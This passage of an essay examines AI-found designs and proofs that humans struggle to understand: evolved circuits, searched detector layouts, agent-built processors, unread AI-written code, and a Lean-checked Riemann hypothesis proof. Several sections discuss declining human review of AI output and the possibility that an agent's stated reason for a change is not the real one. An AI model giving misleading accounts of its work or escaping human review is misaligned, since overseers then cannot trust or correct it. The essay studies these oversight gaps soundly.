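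It is less clear that a determined attempt to explain the layouts would fail. Sengupta's remark seems to describe how they look to an experienced designer, and the press release mentions no attempt to work out why a particular one succeeds. Existing wireless chips are also less well understood than the remark suggests. Live Science notes that manufacturers already refine them by trial and error because people often cannot follow everything that happens inside them.

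Large chipmakers use search in a more limited way. Google has used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to decide where to place components on the chips that run its AI models. Nvidia uses AI at five stages of chip design, including placing components and designing circuits that do arithmetic, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Even if nobody can say why a search put a block of memory in one corner, people designed the block and know what it does. Its position affects the chip's speed, size and power consumption, but not what the chip is supposed to compute.

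### Thompson's tone detector

A much older circuit is harder to explain. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. The chip is a grid of small cells, each of which can combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits.

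The circuit had to tell apart two tones, one of 1,000 cycles a second and the other of 10,000. Its output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the cycles would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The chip's cells react within a few billionths of a second, much less than the thousandth of a second that a cycle of the lower tone lasts. Many people thought the task was impossible.

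Thompson started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. To make each new generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from the higher scorers, splicing pairs of strings together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. The output was clean after about 4,100 generations, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks, and he worked on something else while it ran.

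To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and left it that way if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. One of these cells didn't send its own result anywhere, but holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

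The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip had stayed within five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the best circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model.

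According to Thompson, human engineers do not build circuits like this because designing one on paper would require solving equations covering every piece of metal and silicon at once. Instead, they divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts can affect each other, and repeat this at the next level up. These restrictions are largely why engineers can understand conventional circuits, but they also rule out many efficient designs. An evolutionary search that scores real hardware does not need these restrictions.

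Thompson and Paul Layzell later analyzed the circuit and found that it responds to how long its input stays high. When the input goes high, all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 billionths of a second, and nothing switches until the input drops again. The output then settles on the right value within 200 billionths of a second. The circuit must therefore keep some trace of the pulse's length while it appears to be completely inactive. To check that it was inactive, they measured its power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse, and built a detector for very short spikes, which found none. Neither their simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

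Thompson and Layzell explained most of the rest. After each pulse, one group of cells starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other groups turn this into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie next to the paths between the groups and affect the timing of the signals. Thompson and Layzell also considered whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of normal operation, the question that would matter most to anyone who wanted to use it. They judged this very unlikely, because each cycle of the input resets the cells to a known state. People who call the circuit a complete mystery therefore exaggerate, but the physical effect at its centre did remain unexplained.

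Engineers understand less about Thompson's circuit than about the Princeton chips. A simulator can reproduce a Princeton chip's behavior, so known physics is enough to predict it, and engineers lack only the reasons for its form. No simulation reproduced the behavior of Thompson's circuit. The difference comes from how each search scored its candidates. A simulator includes only the physics its programmers put in, so a design that wins in the simulator and performs as predicted once built probably relies on nothing else. Thompson scored his candidates on a real chip, so the winner could depend on any property of that particular chip.

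Not all designs found by search depend on one particular chip. *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, reports that the college's inverse-designed devices keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing. Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. If this worked, engineers could make such a circuit more dependable without understanding it any better.

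### Gravitational-wave detectors

Among designs found by search, physicists have made the most progress in explaining those for gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

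*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; final version in *Physical Review X*, 2025) describes a computer search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. An arrangement is hard to improve step by step because a mirror is either there or not, and ten optical elements already allow more than 100 million arrangements. The team solved this with a template, a grid of cells that each contain a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could move gradually from one arrangement to another by adjusting numbers, such as how much light each mirror lets through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers.

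The program, called Urania, started from thousands of settings, many of them random, and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the simulated sensitivity. This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The simulator calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because with fewer, the search found useless designs that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested.

The team compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. They first optimised Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so a design could beat it only by having a better arrangement, and fifty designs did.

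| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same event from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect almost 69 times as many.

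All these gains come from simulations that leave out some of the noise a real detector would have. Krenn and colleagues compared the designs on quantum noise and laser noise. When they later calculated the thermal noise in three simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities (pairs of mirrors that light bounces between). They had to lengthen the cavities to at least five metres and optimise again. The general-purpose design would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

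Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised LIGO, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The researchers took months to understand what the program had done. They first had a computer simplify the designs by making each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible and keeping the change if the sensitivity barely fell. This usually removed most of the lasers. The researchers then replaced complicated parts with simpler equivalents, such as a single mirror in place of a pair that only shifted the phase of the light. Finally, they compared what remained with techniques they already knew.

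In the general-purpose design, two 36-watt lasers feed the arms separately, whereas Voyager has a single 152-watt laser. The light also passes through an additional three-kilometre cavity on its way to the detector. Adhikari's team realised that this was probably a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out in theory decades earlier. Nobody had pursued it in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had had the program's ideas. This is far less than the gains in the table, which come from new layouts tuned to particular targets.

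The supernova design contains a 17-metre cavity whose mirrors weigh only ten grams, so little that the pressure of the light moves them. The researchers explained the cavity as an "optical spring", in which this movement amplifies the signal. To check the explanation, they gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation so that light could no longer move it. The comparison showed that the movement makes the signal about a thousand times stronger and increases the noise only slightly, which is strong evidence that they understood the design.

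The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers had to give up half of its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain. They understand that simpler version, but still can't explain what gave the original the other half of its sensitivity. If other systems are similar, people may sometimes have to choose between the version that works best and the version they can explain.

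The paper explains three of the fifty designs in detail. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, where Mario Krenn worked, describes many of the program's tricks as still "completely alien" to the researchers. For now, the reasons behind those designs are knowledge humans have never had. The general-purpose design is a less clear case, because much of the theory was already in the literature and the new part was the idea of using it this way.

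Krenn and Champion (2026) describe these detectors, along with some earlier experiments, as set-ups "that no human physicists could find". Even if they are right, people may still be able to understand such designs, as another of Krenn's projects shows. His student Soren Arlt had a program search for ways to entangle two particles that had never interacted, so that they would share a single quantum state. The result looked nothing like the standard method from 1993, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. His team then proved mathematically that it worked and found that it used ideas from a separate field, the study of interference between several photons. It was also simpler than the standard method. A group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University successfully carried out the experiment in 2024.

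*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising solutions that AI systems found. In one, expert players of the board game Go adopted opening patterns discovered by the program AlphaGo Zero. Such collections show that people can learn from a search, but we can't use them to estimate how often people fail to, because a solution that nobody could make sense of is less likely to make a good story.

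### Processors written by AI agents

AI agents also design chips by writing code, and the results are much easier to understand. Engineers describe a digital chip in a hardware language, a kind of programming language that specifies what each part does at each clock tick. Software then turns this description into a layout of gates and wires.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In twelve hours, the agent produced a complete layout designed to run at 1.48 billion clock cycles a second. The chip was not manufactured, but the design scored roughly the same on a standard benchmark as an Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent first wrote a design document that divided the processor into five stages, with rules for each. It then wrote the code, compared its behaviour with a reference simulator, and wrote reports on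 the bugs it found. One report describes how the processor, after jumping to a new place in a program, carried out an instruction it should have discarded, and so stored a wrong value. A processor engineer could check this report line by line, and would recognise the multiplier as a well-known type.

People can also stay involved throughout the design process. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote all the processor code, but a person set the goals, proposed directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. Before each change, a coordinating agent wrote down what it expected the change to achieve and how to test it, a record that the pixelated chips lack.

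The most ambitious case is *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, November 2026), in which agents improved BOOM, an open-source processor that teams at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. Some agents each studied one of eleven parts of the processor, such as the data cache, and proposed an improvement in plain language. Others wrote the code, fixed bugs and shortened the slowest paths through the circuit. In less than a month, with no person involved in the individual changes, the agents produced a processor that ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original. It completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle and ran at a 27% higher clock speed, but took up a third more area.

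This is also design by search, since the system measures each new version and builds on the fastest ones. But each step starts with a proposal that people can read, and the system stores a summary of every version and the exact code changes. The researchers also told the agents to keep the sizes of the processor's parts reasonable and to justify any change in size by comparison with commercial processors. They did this to get a competitive design, but such limits also keep the design within what processor engineers know, much as Thompson's account of human design would suggest.

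The stored reasons need testing, like any explanation from an agent, because a change can make a processor faster for a different reason than the one given. An engineer could undo the change and see whether the delay it was supposed to remove comes back. Cui and colleagues examined the main types of improvement and worked through several examples of the agents' reasoning. Engineers who want to know why the rest of the processor is faster can read the stored changes and logs, which nobody can do for a pixelated filter.

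## Software that no person has read

A program that an AI agent wrote may be too strange for anyone to understand, like Hillis's evolved sorting programs. Or any competent programmer could understand it, but nobody has read it because agents produce code faster than people read it. Either way, a company can end up running software that no person has ever understood. In the second case, somebody could usually fix that by reading the code.

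Unread code is much more common than code too hard for people to understand. Language models learn to program from code that people wrote, so they write in the same languages, with sensible names and comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand.

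AI companies have both problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent examiner, without help from AI. These people would need to understand thoroughly how their software is designed and what it does. They would have to explain the behavior of the model they trained only as well as the rest of the industry could. They could read their code, even if nobody has, but nobody yet knows how to read the model.

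### Comprehension debt

The software developer Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" in 2025 for what builds up when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. They later need time to understand the code before they can safely change it. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) instead compares what a team knows about its code with what it needs to know to maintain it.

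By Osmani's definition, every unread line adds to the debt, even in a script that somebody runs once and deletes. Ahmad's definition excludes code that nobody will need to repair or change, so it is more useful for judging whether people could take back control. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) adds that programmers who use AI heavily can have little comprehension debt if they test, explain and maintain the results. However, a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of debt.

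The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey prefers the term "cognitive debt". In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Storey writes that this debt "lives in the brains of the developers", who may lose track of a program even if its code is easy to understand. One of Storey's examples is a student team that, by week seven of its project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain why they had made some design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Storey (2026) describes this, in terms much like Naur's, as the team losing its shared theory of the program.

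Both terms borrow from technical debt, but the problem is a different one. It also differs from the problem of inherited code.

| | What is wrong | Did anyone ever understand the code? | How a team notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | The code contains shortcuts | Usually, including whoever took the shortcut | Changes become slow and awkward |
| Inherited code | The people who understood it have left | Yes, at least part by part | Nobody can answer questions about it |
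| Comprehension debt | Nobody has learned how the code works | Often not | A change or repair goes wrong |

A program can have little technical debt but a great deal of comprehension debt. As Ahmad points out, the code may be good and pass every test even though its developers don't understand it. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought of. Osmani's example is an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it across the screen, which nobody would have thought to test for.

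Most of the knowledge missing from inherited code was once held by someone and then lost, whereas no one has ever known how an unread program works. This is an unusually mild case of never-held knowledge, since anyone with the right training and enough time can get most of it from the code. The reasons for the design may be harder to find, because they may be in the AI agent's logs or not recorded anywhere.

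### How much code people still read

Programmers who want to change a shared program usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers submitted from January 2024 to April 2026 at one company, which sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The engineers did so in ten months, and by then the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

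The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share of changes that at least one human reviewer looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed about 84% of changes by the end of the study, up from 19%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically, so it was deliberately deploying code that no human reviewer had read.

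For about four in five of the AI-written changes, there is no written evidence that a second person thought about the code. The developer who submitted the change may still have read it carefully, and so may a reviewer who approved it without comment.

Reviewers did not seem to find AI-written code especially hard to follow. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The AI-attributed changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval, but they went through no extra rounds of revision. This pattern suggests that reviewers were short of time.

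Reading all the new code would take a lot of work, but it is possible. The company's software grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. If a programmer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, reading the extra 2.5 million lines once would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a week for each of the company's several hundred engineers. Understanding the code would take longer, because agents also rewrite existing lines and because someone can read every line without seeing how the parts interact. Even so, the argument's first premise looks true of much new software if it means that nobody understands it, but mostly false if it means that nobody could.

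The unread code is also unevenly spread. Developers who started using AI completed about 44% more changes in the company's code collections created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was about 12% and could have been due to chance. A company like this may therefore have problems with both an old core whose authors have left and newer services whose code few people have read.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI software. They compared code changes at 224 organisations in early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written code, with changes from late 2025 to June 2026. The amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate was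 36% of the early 2024 level. Part of this decline may reflect longer changes, because a reviewer who writes three comments on every change will have a lower rate on longer ones.

The largest gap in review was for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, each with at least 300 accepted in a single quarter. Human reviewers looked at about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later. Among projects active throughout, the later figure was about 40%.

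Some people at AI companies no longer routinely read code. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created the programming agent Claude Code, has published a list of stages in the adoption of AI and places Anthropic at the third, where AI tools review the code and people step in only when something unusual happens. Individual remarks like these cannot establish how common the practice is, but Cherny is describing a deliberate way of working.

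Unread code has not yet caused an obvious rise in failures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers showed no sign of fixing more bugs in the two weeks after an AI-written change. However, the researchers had no data on outages, so they could not tell whether engineers now take longer to find the cause of one. An Anthropic employee whom Bodkin and colleagues quote describes a similar problem: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". The employee doesn't say in that remark whether customers noticed or how long the repairs took, so it is weak evidence that operators face failures they cannot diagnose. Supporting that claim would require records of actual outages.

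### What programmers learn from AI-written code

Programmers used to learn how a program worked largely by writing it. Several studies have examined what they learn when an AI writes the code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The programmers who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

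The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the debugging gap was largest because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. An operator needs both skills to repair an unfamiliar system, but if this explanation is right, using AI may weaken the ability to diagnose faults more than the ability to read code.

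Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had it write code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic also cautions in its summary of the trial that a quiz taken straight after a task may not predict long-term skill.

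Larger trials of AI assistance and learning have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a test taken without AI. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later performance without AI. In both cases, the results varied with how people used the assistant. In the first trial, people who asked for explanations gained the most, and in the others, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

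Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, observes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. This makes it hard for a manager to judge what employees understand.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 graduate students understood a program they had to maintain. Each student added a feature to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Their code passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. But on questions about how the application worked, they scored 48% after using Copilot and 52% after working without AI. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions.

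The difference between 48% and 52% could easily be due to chance, and 15 students are too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. But every student did the task without Copilot first and had worked on the same application for up to half an hour before using Copilot, so one would expect their scores to rise. The 52% also shows that people who change a program by hand may understand only about half of what a test asks about it. Studies that compare AI-assisted programmers with an ideal of full understanding would therefore exaggerate how much understanding people lose by using AI.

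Ahmad's study covers a longer period. Teams of undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, 207 students in all, spent eight weeks building an app and wrote 621 diary entries about it. Ahmad found four ways in which they built up comprehension debt:

- They pasted in code they did not understand, and had trouble when they needed to change it later.
- They asked an AI that could not see the rest of their project, then lacked the knowledge to adapt its answer.
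- They came to rely on AI and put less effort into reading documentation and working through errors.
- They missed mistakes in the AI's answers because they knew too little to recognise them.

Other students avoided the problem by asking the AI to explain code, or by rewriting its code until they understood it. All of this comes from the students' own accounts. Ahmad did not test their understanding or compare them with students who worked without AI, so the diaries can show how comprehension debt arises but not how often it does or how much of it is due to AI.

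*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people could take over from an AI. In the study, 78 beginners had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, another could use it freely, and a third had to get past an "Explanation Gate". Whenever the AI wrote a block of code for people in the third group, they had to explain in their own words why it worked, and a second AI decided whether the explanation was good enough. If it wasn't, they received a few guiding questions and tried again.

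Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and planted a bug in each application. The application no longer waited for the database to confirm that a student had joined a course, and it no longer corrected the display if the request failed. So a course could appear on the student's list and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| Group | Average score for the application | Average time to build it | Failed to fix the bug |
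|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 8 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 20 of 26 |
| AI with Explanation Gate | 89% | 65 minutes | 10 of 26 |

The two AI groups built applications of similar quality, but Sankaranarayanan reports failure rates of 77% without the gate and 39% with it. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to give an acceptable explanation. Even beginners could explain the code after some prompting, which supports the view that most AI-written code is readable.

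The gate's benefit may be smaller in ordinary work. Participants had been questioned on how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the application stores. The planted bug was a fault in those updates, so they had in effect practised for the test. The comparison with the group that worked without AI is also uneven, because those participants had finished only 42% of the required features and probably had less code to search. Experienced programmers might not need a gate, and Sankaranarayanan says a two-hour session cannot show what happens over months of work on a large system.

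Unlike most programmers, these participants could not ask an AI for help with a bug. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to everyday productivity, but it is a good model of the situation in the argument's third premise, where people need to repair a system without relying on the AI that built it.

As a real-world parallel, Sankaranarayanan cites a security failure in early 2026 involving Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents. Developers had set up agents with AI-generated settings they did not fully understand, which left them open to attack. The security firm Wiz found a major vulnerability in the site. Specialists could understand the problem once they looked, so this software too had gone unread but was not beyond human understanding.

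### Compilers and libraries

Programmers have long run code they never read. Hardly anyone looks at the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and most programs also use libraries of code that other people wrote. Some people in the industry therefore see AI as the next step in a long progression, with programmers writing in English and reading the code as rarely as they now read machine instructions.

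They are right that people can control a program without reading every line. Otherwise, people would have lost control of nearly all software decades ago. The comparison also works well for a small piece of code with a precise job. If an agent writes a function that sorts a list, a programmer can test it and use it much like a sorting function from a library.

It works less well for whole applications. A programming language has exact rules, so the source code determines what the compiled program should do. Somebody who understands the source can predict how the program will behave, and when it fails, a debugger can show which line was running. A description in English leaves many more decisions open. Osmani points out that two engineers working from the same description will build systems that behave differently in many ways, and that a description detailed enough to prevent this would be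 more or less the program itself. Somebody who has read only the instructions to an agent doesn't know what it decided in the cases the instructions left out.

To change a compiled program, a programmer edits the source code and compiles it again, discarding the old machine instructions. An agent usually edits the code it wrote before. If it started again from the same English instructions, the new program might behave differently in ways nobody had asked for. The agent's code is therefore the only complete record of what the software does. For a compiled program, that record is the source code, which at least one person traditionally understood because they had written it.

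Compilers have also earned trust in a way that a newly written application cannot. Millions of programmers use the same few compilers, so someone is likely to run into any serious error, and the compiler's maintainers can explain and correct it. Popular libraries have the same advantage, but wide use doesn't guarantee that serious errors are found quickly. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read the memory of servers for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Very few people were checking the code that millions relied on. Still, some people knew the code well enough to fix the bug quickly once they learned of it. An application that an agent wrote for a single company may have nobody who knows its code that well.

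Formal verification could make AI-written code more like compiled code by proving that it meets a precise specification, but someone would still have to write and understand that specification. For now, companies more often have a second AI read what the first one wrote. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that staff have "no choice" but to do this with the output of the company's Astra model. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. A second AI may well catch the first one's mistakes. It can also explain the code far faster than people could work it out themselves, though they would still have to test the explanation.

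## Mathematical and scientific results that are checked but not explained

Tests show only that a program works in the cases somebody tried, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can be certain a theorem is true without understanding why. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject.

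### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis has consequences for the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x × ln(x) ÷ (8π) for every x above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

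The hypothesis itself concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. As Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains, Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same result:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about the zeta function are therefore also facts about the primes.

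Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at all the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on). These zeros are easy to account for, so mathematicians call them trivial. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that their real part is always exactly ½. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and a zero with a real part above ½ would add an unusually large one. People had used computers to check trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but this could not rule out one further along.

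### The release and the checks

It took Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, about six weeks to find a proof of the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and he released it on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern, for example, how many primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the total as 17,374,215 lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the files and no comments.

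Reading the lines at 300 an hour would take about thirty years of full-time work. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. His note put its length at more than 250,000 pages, a figure several news reports repeated. Three days later he withdrew the figure, calling it a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

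Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier steps and the axioms by fixed logical rules. The kernel does not use the author's reputation or reasons. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof within a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it, based on four checks.

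1. The statement is correct. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people processed them without errors and got the same complete proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers copied Mathlib's statement into a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
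4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. All of them worked on an export that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the files could have interfered.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs were faulty.

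Human referees have rarely been this certain about a very long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that a panel of referees worked on it for years and was reportedly 99% certain that it was correct. Hales and his collaborators confirmed the proof in 2014 with a computer-checked version.

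J. L. Nielsen argued early on that Alpöge's proof was invalid because some conditions in the code are true of everything. This objection prompted an independent audit of the files, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026). Such a condition may be useless or misleadingly named, but it cannot make a false theorem provable. If a later step needed a stronger condition, the kernel would reject that step.

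The same kind of check can also expose a bad argument. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A referee doubted the proof and suggested putting it into Lean. When Fukui did so, he had to write out a claim that his manuscript had skipped. He had relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, but he needed the stronger claim that they never take a square value. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Fukui could not prove the stronger claim, so the problem remained unsolved.

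### What a person still has to read

A person needs to read only the final statements, and understand the definitions they use, to know what Alpöge proved. The millions of lines in between affect whether the theorem follows but not what it means. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements, which take up about twenty lines. In English, the statement about the zeta function is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of ½, unless s is a negative even number or equals 1.

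Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The clause about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a side effect Mathlib's zeta function has a value of about −0.977 at 1. An early version of the statement did not exclude 1, and two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that it would be trivially false if the accidental value happened to be 0, since 1 would then count as a zero away from the line. Lean would still have accepted the faulty definition, because the code was valid.

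The statements about L-functions need more care because they came with the release and were not already in Mathlib. They concern zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions also have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so the statements would have been false if their range had included 0. Fukui argues that people should examine a statement more closely when whoever proved it also chose it.

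Mathematicians can also test a statement by deriving something familiar from it. Maier reports that the proof, combined with earlier work in Lean, yields Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not involve zeros. Under the inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). Anyone can check a single case with a calculator. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878.

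The check is so reliable partly because mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it. Engineers rarely have such a short and settled statement of what a system should do.

### How the proof works

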